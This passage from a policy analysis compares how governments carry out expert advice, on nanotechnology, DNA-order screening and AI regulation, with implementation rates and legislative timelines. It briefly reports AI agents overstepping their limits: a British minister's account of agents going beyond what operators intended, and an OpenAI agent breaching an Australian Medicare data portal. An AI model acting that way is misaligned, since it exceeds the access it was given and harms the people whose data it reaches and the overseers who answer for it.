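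The government was much less willing to compel companies to report. In 2006 the academies had said that the environment department should quickly make the voluntary scheme compulsory if few companies joined. In 2007 the council recommended considering compulsion as a last resort if a two-year review found that the scheme had failed. The scheme had drawn 13 responses by June 2009. The UK Government refused a new legal duty to report suspected risks and leaned towards a revised voluntary scheme. It said it would reconsider compulsion if industry did not respond, almost the same condition the council had set two years earlier. The national strategy of March 2010, summarised in Nanowerk's *UK launches nanotechnology strategy* (2010), promised only to explore a new scheme. France made annual reporting compulsory in 2013, but Britain did not.

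Other binding rules came from the European Union, which set most British chemical and product law at the time. In July 2013, nine years after the academies recommended such labels for consumer products, EU cosmetics rules began requiring ingredient lists to mark nanomaterials with the word "nano". Changes to REACH, the main chemicals law, took longer. REACH requires companies to register a substance only if they make or import at least one tonne a year, a threshold designed for ordinary chemicals. The British government acknowledged the problem in 2009 and pressed the European Commission to move faster. Specific information requirements for nanomaterials took effect in January 2020, fifteen and a half years after the academies' report, but the one-tonne threshold remained.

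Both changes are weak evidence of how Britain responds to its own advisers, because the European Parliament and the other member states had their own reasons to act.

### The American scorecard on synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, often using DNA made to order. In May 2010 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that they had made a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. President Barack Obama asked his bioethics commission to study the implications, and it published 18 recommendations that December. The commission asked the White House to coordinate the agencies involved, review public spending on the field and look for gaps in how regulators assess the risks of releasing organisms. It set 18-month deadlines for several of these tasks. It saw no need for a moratorium or a new agency.

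The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, launched an online scorecard in February 2012 to track the government's progress. At the launch, the center found no federal activity on seven of the 18 recommendations. When the 18 months ended in mid-2012, the government had not fully addressed any of the recommendations.

The government had fully completed none of the 18 recommendations, but it had taken some action on 11 of them (61%). Taking some action is an even weaker standard than partial implementation, while full completion may be impossible for open-ended requests, such as continuing to reassess risks.

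Eighteen months is also a short time, although 22% of the Solarium Commission's recommendations had been implemented after 17 months. If each of the 18 bioethics recommendations had independently had the same 22% chance, the probability that none would be implemented was about 1%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the two bodies made different requests and were graded by different standards. The Solarium Commission also had closer ties to Congress.

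### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders is a safeguard with a much longer record. Companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, so someone could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. Screening means comparing each order with the sequences of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that federal agencies develop standards for screening.

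| Date | Step in the United States | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | Federal biosecurity advisers recommend screening standards | None |
| October 2010 | Health department issues guidance for sellers of double-stranded DNA | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | Department extends the guidance to more products, sellers and users | Voluntary |
| April 2024 | White House framework tells federally funded researchers to buy from sellers that screen | Condition of funding, due to start in 2025 |
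| May 2025 | President Trump orders officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days | Replacement pending |

The advisers waited three years and ten months for voluntary guidance. In 2009, before the guidance came out, several large sellers formed a consortium and adopted their own screening rules. The guidance partly described what responsible companies were already doing, so it is hard to say how much screening it caused.

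The first serious attempt to require screening was a framework that came more than 17 years after the advice and applied to buyers with federal money rather than to every seller. President Biden had ordered it in an executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 90-day deadline for replacing the framework passed that August without a new one. At the end of 2025, 19 years after the advice, no federal statute required all American sellers to screen their orders. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

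Relying on voluntary action is a bigger problem for screening than it was for land clean-up with nanoparticles. Each company that held back from using nanoparticles reduced the amount released, but a person who wants to make a weapon can look for the one seller that does not screen. That seller also has a price advantage, because screening costs money. A national law would remove this advantage at home, but it would not solve the problem completely, because customers could still order from abroad.

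### How far two cases can be generalised

In both countries, the government was quickest to take steps that required little change from companies and departments. British officials set up a coordination group within a year, and a ministerial group existed by 2009. The US government issued screening guidance. Few people lose anything from such steps, whereas money for research has to come from other programmes and a legal duty imposes costs on companies that can object. Similarly, proposed intelligence reforms met the most resistance when they took power from the people who had to approve them.

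Governments sometimes fund or require precautions before they see harm. British spending on nanotoxicology rose after the critical review, and the EU passed binding rules on nanomaterials. But on this record, money and legal duties came years after guidance or coordination, and often in a weaker form than the experts had wanted.

Even that claim rests on two cases, which are not a random sample. They are well documented because an outside body chose to check on the government, perhaps because progress already looked poor. If so, they would make governments seem less responsive than they usually are. They could also make governments seem more responsive than usual, because both governments had commissioned the advice and must have had some interest in the answer. Governments may respond less to advice they did not request.

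The two cases include 39 recommendations, but these are not 39 independent tests, because a single decision not to give the British coordination group a budget affected several of the nanotechnology requests at once. For a forecaster, the cases are better evidence about the order in which governments adopt measures than about the share they eventually adopt. To estimate that share, researchers would need to list every early warning that expert bodies gave over some period, including those that no one followed up. They would also need to trace each warning for at least 15 years, since a shorter study would have missed the REACH rules.

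## What governments have done with advice on AI

Governments have implemented few of the AI recommendations whose outcomes have been tracked. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) made 35 recommendations to federal agencies in December 2023, and by GAO's count the agencies had implemented four by July 2025. The Australian government took 16 months to reply to a Senate committee's 13 recommendations. It accepted about half of them, but none of the four that depended on a new AI law. Most of the advice is three years old or less, so these figures show only early progress.

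Most of the recommendations with a known outcome concern governments' own use of AI. Fewer concern the companies that develop it, although those companies make many of the decisions that determine the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Australia's reply to a Senate committee

In March 2024, the Australian Senate set up a committee on adopting AI. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) made 13 recommendations, the first of which was a new law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The government had already set out that option in its own proposals paper. It replied to the committee on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026).

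Ministers grouped the committee's recommendations under seven themes and described what the government was doing about each theme, but never stated which recommendations they accepted. The codes in this table are therefore judgements, made on the five-point scale from Russell and Benton's study of British committees.

| | The committee's request | The government's position | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
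| 1 | Pass a dedicated law on high-risk AI | Existing laws will remain the foundation | Rejected |
| 2 | Define high-risk uses in that law by principles, with a list of examples | No such law planned | Rejected |
| 3 | Put general-purpose models on the list | No such law planned | Rejected |
| 4 | Keep increasing support for Australian AI | New funding round for businesses and researchers | Fully accepted |
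| 5 | Treat AI that affects rights at work as high-risk | No such definition planned | Rejected |
| 6 | Extend workplace safety law to AI | A review is considering AI | Neither |
| 7 | Consult workers and employers on further rules | Talks with unions and business will continue | Fully accepted |
| 8 | Keep consulting creative workers | Consultation continues | Fully accepted |
| 9 | Make developers disclose and pay for copyrighted training data | Examining licensing, silent on compulsory disclosure | Neither |
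| 10 | Urgently consult on paying creators for AI outputs based on their work | Has consulted on licensing and is considering the feedback | Partly accepted |
| 11 | Adopt a privacy review's proposals on automated decisions | Disclosure duty from December 2026, individual right to information still under consideration | Partly accepted |
| 12 | Create a legal framework and a monitoring body for automated decisions in government | Had already accepted both, framework in development | Fully accepted |
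| 13 | Coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure | Developing voluntary data centre principles with the states | Fully accepted |

On this coding, the government accepted seven of the 13 recommendations (54%) in full or in part, compared with 40% in Russell and Benton's British sample. With so few recommendations, the difference could be due to chance. Recommendations 2, 3 and 5 are the hardest to code, because ministers never addressed them separately. Coding them as neither accepted nor rejected would cut the rejections from four to one but leave the acceptance rate unchanged. Applying Monk's rule for Australian committees, which excludes requests to continue an existing policy, would remove recommendations 4 and 8 and lower the rate to five of 11 (45%).

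The government accepted, at least in part, all six recommendations that asked it to spend money, consult, coordinate or regulate its own systems. Of the other seven, which would have put new duties on companies or employers, it accepted only recommendation 11, and only in part. Four of those seven failed because of a single decision not to pass an AI law, but even if they count as one, the government accepted only one of four.

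The acceptance rate also excludes some of the government's action on safety. The government committed A$29.8 million over four years to an AI Safety Institute, which was not among the 13 recommendations. The institute will test frontier models and advise regulators but will not be a regulator itself. Many of the measures in the reply come from the National AI Plan of December 2025, so ministers had made some of their decisions at least four months before they told the committee.

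A wait of 16 months is shorter than the 676-day average that Brennan found for House of Representatives committees, but it was still too long for some of the advice. The committee had published an interim report in October 2024. *Fakes* (barnoldlaw, 2024) reproduces the report's first recommendation, which was for voluntary codes on watermarking AI-generated content before the next federal election. The election took place in 2025, but the government didn't publish its guide for businesses on labelling such content until that December, and it replied to the committee four months later. Any action after the election could only help with later ones, though the delay may have done little harm, because a federal taskforce concluded that AI had not interfered with the running of the 2025 election.

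### GAO's 35 recommendations

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined whether the main civilian agencies had met the AI requirements already in laws, presidential orders and White House guidance. Ten of 23 agencies had met all the requirements that applied to them individually. Most of the 35 recommendations were small requests by Russell and Benton's standards, asking the other agencies and a few central offices to do what those requirements already called for.

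| GAO's request | Recommendations | Implemented by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct the agency's inventory of its AI uses | 15 | 0 |
| Plan to bring each AI application into line with a 2020 order on trustworthy AI, or retire it | 10 | 0 |
| Review the agency's powers to regulate AI and submit a plan | 4 | 1 |
| Government-wide guidance, coordination and workforce planning | 6 | 3 |

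The agencies agreed with 28 of the 35 recommendations (80%), three of them only partly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which has the most recent dated count, reports that four of the 35 (11%) had been implemented after 19 months. Including two more that were partly implemented would raise the rate to 17%. GAO's public list still shows four closed as implemented and 31 open, although most of its notes date from 2024. GAO testified to Congress in September 2025 that the Department of Veterans Affairs had still not implemented the recommendation on its inventory.

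These are poor results by GAO's usual standards. Its past data suggest that agencies implement about 70% of recommendations within four years. At a steady pace, they would have implemented about 28% after 19 months, or 10 of the 35. Agencies may well start slowly and catch up later, but they also missed their own deadlines. Seven had told the auditors they would finish work on 14 recommendations by the end of January 2025. Six months later, none of the 14 counted as implemented.

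The true number could be higher, because GAO does not close a recommendation without evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that it had acted on both recommendations it received, but it did not send documents to show this. The White House budget office also published a new government-wide inventory of AI uses in December 2024, so some agencies may have corrected their entries without GAO counting the change. If all 15 had done so, the implementation rate would be 54% rather than 11%.

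The four implemented recommendations are weak evidence that GAO's advice had much effect. One called for the budget office to publish a roadmap for its AI policy. The office disagreed, because President Biden's October 2023 order on AI already listed actions and deadlines. GAO decided that the order satisfied the recommendation, although it came out several weeks before the final report. The Office of Personnel Management implemented two others, but it had told GAO before publication that the work was done or nearly done. Only one of the 35 recommendations (3%), for the Department of Transportation's plan, was implemented with no sign that work was already under way. This count may understate GAO's influence, since agencies see drafts of its reports and can start work early.

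One of the four, the roadmap recommendation, also lost its basis when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but in July GAO still counted it as implemented.

The 2023 review excluded the Department of Defense because GAO had recently reported on it separately. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the department's responsible use of AI, GAO suggested that Congress consider directing the department to implement GAO's earlier AI recommendations. The department had probably not been acting on them promptly, since GAO would otherwise have had little reason to involve Congress. The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI contained 64 lines of work, but Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the plan had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026. In January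 2026, the department had issued a new strategy that prioritized faster AI development.

### Britain: late delivery and quick acceptance

For most of the time that British parliamentary committees have advised on AI, they did not press for new laws. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI advised against general AI legislation at that stage. The Lords followed up in December 2020 with a warning to the government against complacency. In August 2023 the Commons science committee asked for a narrowly focused AI bill in the next session of Parliament, but the government left it out of its programme that November. Whether to legislate was still an open question three years after that request, when the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether the government still considered companies' voluntary commitments sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety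 and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Progress on the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) is better documented. The report is mainly about helping departments adopt AI, including by replacing old computer systems and recruiting people with digital skills. The government replied three months later, in June 2025, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025). In May 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote to the committee about six outstanding items. The dates below come from a summary of that letter, Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

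| Item | Original date | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cost of outdated systems | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track the money set aside to fix them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Address the digital skills gap | March 2026 | Reported complete on 11 May |
| Improve how departments buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Strengthen digital leadership (two items) | June 2026 | December 2026 |

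The department moved five deadlines by between six and about ten months, and finished the sixth item about two months late. The main reasons it gave were the time needed to find enough staff and changes in how government was organised. The six items are a poor basis for an implementation rate because they come from a letter about unfinished work, which leaves out anything the department had already completed.

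The one recommendation reported as complete, on skills, had not been fully carried out. The department reported it as complete in May based on an update about its plans. When the committee wrote in June to ask about progress, the department's most senior civil servant, Emran Mian (2026), conceded that the government did not have clear forecasts of how many people with AI skills it would need. The workforce strategy that was supposed to provide much of the detail had not yet been published. Mian did give a measurable target for digital, data and cyber specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5%. Elston and Zhang found similar cases among the committee's older recommendations.

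Mian signed that letter on 14 July. Just over a week later, peers questioned ministers about the new government's decision to disband the department (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Whichever departments took over its work also inherited the five unfinished items.

The government accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan much more readily. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote it at the government's request, and most of its 50 recommendations aimed to expand computing power, open up data and spread the use of AI. The government agreed to take forward all 50 on 13 January 2025, the day it published the plan. Ministers may well prefer advice about growth to advice about safety, but the plan is weak evidence for this. They knew what it contained before they published it, so anything they would have refused had probably been dropped by then. Parliamentary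 committees do not usually give ministers the chance to have recommendations dropped before publication. Agreeing on the first day also does not mean quick delivery, as the Public Accounts Committee's experience with similar advice suggests.

### Recent advice about AI developers

Most British advice that directly concerns AI developers is too recent to have a measurable outcome. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee argued that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) counts 20 recommendations in the report, including a duty on developers to check for harm and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions.

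Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which found ten gaps in how Britain deals with the risks of AI. For example, the government has no legal power to get access to models, and companies do not have to report incidents. Other gaps concern independent checks of companies' safety claims and the power to stop a dangerous system. Most of the ten gaps could be closed only with new legal duties or powers, and the Australian government largely turned down requests of that kind.

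The British government's position before the second report was hard to classify. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan described several incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". If ministers gave that answer to a specific recommendation, the recommendation would count as neither accepted nor rejected. In Russell and Benton's sample, a third of such replies still led to at least some action, but the share is probably lower for new duties on developers.

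The statement also shows how much AI can change while a committee waits for a reply. The government's AI Security Institute measures the length of cyber tasks that the most capable models can finish reliably. According to Narayan, its tests showed that this length had been doubling every five months since late 2024. The Australian Senate committee published its final report around then. At that pace, the length would have grown roughly ninefold by the time the Australian government replied.

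### Comparing the rates

The table below combines these records with three others. In early 2025 an Australian parliamentary audit committee recommended a common framework for AI across government (GovTech Review, *Audit Committee recommends whole-of-government framework for AI use*, 2025). An Irish parliamentary committee made 85 recommendations in December 2025, which are too recent to score. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors asked four American agencies to start collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and all four agreed. Blank cells mean the value is unknown rather than zero. Acceptance includes partial acceptance.

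| Adviser and subject | Published | Number | Reply | Accepted | Implemented | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords AI committee | April 2018 | | June 2018 | | | |
| Commons science committee, AI governance | August 2023 | | | | | |
| GAO, federal AI requirements | December 2023 | 35 | December 2023 | 80% | 11% | July 2025 |
| Australian Senate committee | November 2024 | 13 | April 2026 | 54% | | April 2026 |
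| AI Opportunities Action Plan | January 2025 | 50 | January 2025 | 100% | | January 2025 |
| Australian audit committee | Early 2025 | | | | | |
| Public Accounts Committee, AI in government | March 2025 | | June 2025 | | | July 2026 |
| Irish parliamentary committee | December 2025 | 85 | | | | |
| GAO, AI purchasing | April 2026 | 4 | April 2026 | 100% | | April 2026 |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | September 2026 | 20 | | | | |
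| Commons business committee, AI safety | November 2026 | | | | | |

Acceptance rates seem to depend on who would have to change. Governments accepted most of the advice about their own use of AI. The rate was 80% or more in both GAO reports, and the Australian government had already accepted its committee's request on automated decisions in government. But the Australian government accepted none of the recommendations aimed specifically at AI developers. This fits the earlier records on nanotechnology and DNA screening, where legal duties on companies came late or not at all. However, the evidence about developers comes mainly from a single government's reply, and most of it concerns one decision about one law.

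High acceptance has not led to quick implementation. After 19 months, agencies had implemented three of the 25 GAO recommendations they fully agreed with, or 12%. Russell and Benton found that the British government implemented 84% of the recommendations it had fully accepted. The British figure includes partial action and often covers a much longer period, so the gap should narrow. Still, a forecast of 84% for the AI recommendations would have been far too high for at least the first year and a half.

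Safety advice is harder to compare with advice on adoption. In GAO's set, agencies had implemented none of the 25 recommendations on inventories and trustworthy-AI plans, which are meant to let someone see and control the risks of the systems in use. They had implemented three of the six government-wide recommendations, and those three concerned support for AI use or the supply of expert staff. This difference could be explained more simply by the coordination required than by a preference for adoption. A single central office could satisfy each of the three with one document, whereas an accurate inventory needs information from every part of an agency and yearly updates. The Public Accounts Committee's advice also needed action across many departments, and its implementation ran late even though the advice was mostly about adoption.

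Nobody can yet compare how often governments carry out advice about AI developers once they have accepted it. The Australian government accepted none of the recommendations aimed directly at developers, and the two British reports are only weeks or months old.

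## From expert advice to binding rules for AI developers

Governments have sometimes turned expert advice about AI developers into law very quickly. California had a law in force six and a half months after its expert group published its final report in June 2025, but the European Union took more than five and a half years to get from its experts' recommendations to the first bans under its AI Act. In other cases, an American president revoked his predecessor's order, a Canadian bill died in Parliament, and the British government has yet to introduce the bill it promised in 2024. Including such cases raises the typical wait from about 20 months to more than two years.

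### Four laws and their dates

The table gives the date of each step and, in brackets, the number of months since the starting point, to the nearest half-month. New York and Illinois had no expert commission of their own, so New York's count starts with the bill. Illinois's count starts with California's expert report because Illinois legislators modelled much of their law on California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

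| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Expert report, 17 June 2025 | Bill, March 2025 | California's report, 17 June 2025 | Expert recommendations, 26 June 2019 |
| Bill | Introduced 7 January 2025, before the report | Introduced March 2025 | Passed Senate 22 May 2026 (11) | Proposed 21 April 2021 (22) |
| Signature | 29 September 2025 (3.5) | 19 December 2025 (about 9) | 6 July 2026 (12.5) | 13 June 2024 (59.5) |
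| Legal force | 1 January 2026 (6.5) | 1 January 2027 (about 22) | 1 January 2027 (18.5) | 1 August 2024 (61) |
| First duty | 1 January 2026 (6.5) | 1 January 2027 (about 22) | 1 January 2027 (18.5) | 2 February 2025 (67) |
| Later duties | | | Audits, 1 January 2028 (30.5) | High-risk systems, 2 December 2027 (101) and 2 August 2028 (109) |

California looks fastest partly because its legislative effort began before the experts reported. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September amid industry opposition, according to *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Newsom then convened the experts, who published a draft in March 2025 and the final report in June. By then SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, had passed the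 state Senate, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a legislative record. Wiener expanded the bill after the report came out.

Counting from SB 1047, California took 23 months to impose a duty on developers. That is the better guide to how long a legislature takes to act on an idea that companies oppose. The shorter figure reflects a legislature that already had a bill moving and a governor who had asked for the advice. Expanding the bill also lost it some support. The Senate passed the first version 37–0 (*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, 2025), but the vote on the final text was 29–8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

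Transparency and incident reporting were among the report's main recommendations, according to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), and SB 53 kept both. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they plan to manage catastrophic risks, and developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

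In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) favoured outside evaluation of developers' safety claims, but SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how far they use outside evaluators. The law also lacks the compulsory third-party audits in earlier proposals, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*.

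Illinois passed a law requiring the audits about nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the company complies with the Act, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That is a narrower task than testing whether a model is dangerous. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) interprets the Act as also delaying large developers' duty to maintain a safety framework until 2028, while whistleblower protections and disclosures to the state start in 2027.

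New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, five days before the California experts' final report, so the final law is better compared with the original bill than with that report. The final law kept the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours but cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, so the final text dates from three months after her first signature.

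The amendments also changed which companies the law covers. The legislature had defined them by their spending on computing power, but the final version defines them by annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The same amendments created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, which a count of weakened provisions alone would miss.

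Federal action threatens all three state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed New York's law eight days later, and Illinois followed in July. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could override one. Because the three laws are so similar, a successful challenge to one would probably endanger the other two.

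### Europe's longer route

The European Commission appointed its expert group in 2018. In June 2019 the group recommended a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. That idea became the AI Act's ban on social scoring, which took effect in February 2025, although authorities could not issue fines until that August.

The group also wanted the EU to consider compulsory assessments, covering fundamental rights, for private companies' AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The Act's version is narrower and applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The EU has now postponed it along with the other rules on high-risk systems.

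Those rules were due on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, now have until December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The deadline for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready.

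The postponement lengthens the lag but is not a reversal, since the rules had never applied. The amendments also tightened the Act by adding a ban on certain AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026).

The 2019 experts had little influence on the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. Developers had to comply from August 2025, about 51 months after the proposal. The EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement role a year later, and the amendments did not change that date (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). The 67 months in the table therefore measure how long the EU took to act on early advice about AI in general. The wait was shorter for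 rules on the models that most worry safety researchers today, because nobody was asking for such rules in 2019.

### The wait after a law passes

The first duties under California's law applied three months after the governor signed it. In Europe, the main rules for high-risk systems will apply about 42 months after signature. Much of the difference comes from what each law requires. A developer can write and publish its own safety framework without waiting for anyone else. Checking high-risk systems against common requirements takes technical standards, and someone must designate the bodies that do some of the checking.

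British law on automated vehicles, where the risk is easier to understand, followed a similar course. The Law Commission, the statutory body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, published a joint report with its Scottish counterpart in January 2022. The report proposed a new system for authorising self-driving vehicles, under which companies would be responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, rather than the person in the driving seat.

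| Step for automated vehicles | Date | Months since the report |
|---|---|---|
| Law commissions' report | 26 January 2022 | 0 |
| Bill introduced | 8 November 2023 | 21.5 |
| Automated Vehicles Act becomes law | 20 May 2024 | 28 |
| Full regime planned | Second half of 2027 | 65–71 |

This advice had unusually good prospects. The government had asked for it, lawyers had spent more than three years consulting on it, and carmakers wanted legal certainty. The Act adopted the core proposal, protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an authorised vehicle drives. Even so, under the transport department's June 2025 timetable, more than half of the total wait will come after the Act passed, while officials write the detailed regulations and safety principles. The department did bring forward some pilot services to spring 2026.

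A long gap between signature and enforcement also gives opponents time to seek changes. The EU postponed its high-risk rules during such a gap. Laws that require only disclosure are less exposed to this risk, but they do less to limit what developers build.

### Attempts that stalled or were undone

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put duties on frontier developers faster than any of the four laws. It required companies training models above a computing threshold to report to the government on the training and their safety tests. Officials relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, and the first reports were due within 90 days. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reporting regular, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than a year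 after the first reports were due.

In June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated high-impact systems, as part of a larger privacy bill. A House of Commons committee was still working on the bill in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. That ended the session, and all unfinished government bills lapsed. The bill had been before Parliament for two and a half years without a final vote in either chamber.

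Britain has not yet passed its proposed AI bill. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, and the King's Speech that July repeated the commitment in softer terms. The Commons science committee had asked for a bill in 2023. Because ministers have never formally dropped the idea, an analyst would have to record that request as pending after more than three years.

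Australia proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI but dropped the proposal, at least for a time. In September 2024 the government consulted on ten mandatory guardrails and three ways of putting them into law, according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). A temporary expert group had advised on the guardrails. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators instead, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, and ministers took the same position in their reply to the Senate committee.

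These attempts failed or stalled for different reasons. In California the governor vetoed SB 1047, in Canada the parliamentary session ended, in the United States a new president took office, and in Australia ministers changed their minds. Only the Californian governor and the Australian ministers clearly rejected a proposal. A slow timetable is risky even when nobody in government opposes the idea, because it leaves more time for one of these events to stop it.

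### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent developed by OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

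Albanese announced new AI laws on 15 July, two months before the government learned of the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted Australia's decision to legislate. The law firm White & Case notes in *Australian AI Update* that the July plan already reversed the move towards voluntary standards. The plan also included a new Office of AI, and much of it concerned data centres and copyright. When Albanese met state and territory leaders in August, their statement on the laws dealt mainly with data centres' use of energy, water and land (Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026)).

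The breach seems to have changed what the laws would contain. By late September, the laws might include compulsory reporting of security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026). On 10 November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to quickly report cybersecurity incidents to the government. The AI Safety Institute would carry out those checks.

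On the same day, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies. It said it had accepted all 18 and begun to implement them. As with Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, full acceptance is weak evidence of responsiveness.

Some of the recommendations are also worded so loosely that the government could hardly fail to implement them. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. Yet it asked the government only to "consider" compulsory, time-limited safety reporting, the kind of wording that Ireton advises inquiries to avoid. It also recommended that agencies consider changes to the criminal law, including a possible offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. The November announcement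 went further than the review on reporting because it promised penalties.

The November plan revives part of the earlier advice. The Senate committee's first request was for a dedicated AI law, and ministers now intend to pass binding, AI-specific rules in early 2027. The plan also brings back testing, one of the ten guardrails of 2024, as independent assessment of models. But the committee and the guardrails paper concentrated on high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs or credit, whereas the plan puts its safety duties on the companies that build the models. It also includes rapid reporting of incidents to the government, which was not among the ten guardrails.

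A tracker that marked the Senate committee's first recommendation as rejected in April 2026 may therefore have to change it to partly implemented in 2027. In Russell and Benton's British sample, that happened to only 6% of rejected recommendations. Like the attacks of 2001, the breach mostly helped ideas that were already in circulation. All of this is still only a plan. If Australia's Parliament passes the law by March 2027, it will have come 30 months after the guardrails paper, and the first duties may start even later.

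### How the failures change the answer

Estimates of how fast governments regulate AI developers suffer from selection bias if they count only enacted laws, which are the easiest to document. Such estimates leave out proposals that failed, and the only recent proposals they include are those that passed quickly. The next table adds the five attempts that stalled or were undone.

| Attempt | Clock starts | Months to first duty | Position in November 2026 |
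|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Order, October 2023 | 3 | Trump revoked it after 14.5 months |
| California SB 53 | Expert report, June 2025 | 6.5 | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | California's report, June 2025 | 18.5 | Starts January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | About 22 | Starts January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Expert recommendations, June 2019 | 67 | Partly in force |
| California SB 1047 | Bill, February 2024 | Never | Newsom vetoed it after 7.5 months |
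| Canada's AI bill | Bill, June 2022 | Never | Died after 30.5 months |
| Australian guardrails | Proposals paper, September 2024 | None yet | 26 months, new plan announced |
| British frontier AI bill | Committee request, August 2023 | None yet | 38 months, no bill |

The median wait for a first duty is about 20 months for the four laws that still stand. For all nine attempts, the median is the fifth-shortest wait, which will be between 26 and 67 months. Four attempts produced a duty within 22 months. The fifth-shortest wait will be the EU's 67 months unless Australia or Britain takes less time, and neither can now take less than 26 months. If the American order counts as a failure because it did not last, only four of the nine attempts have succeeded and the median can't be calculated yet.

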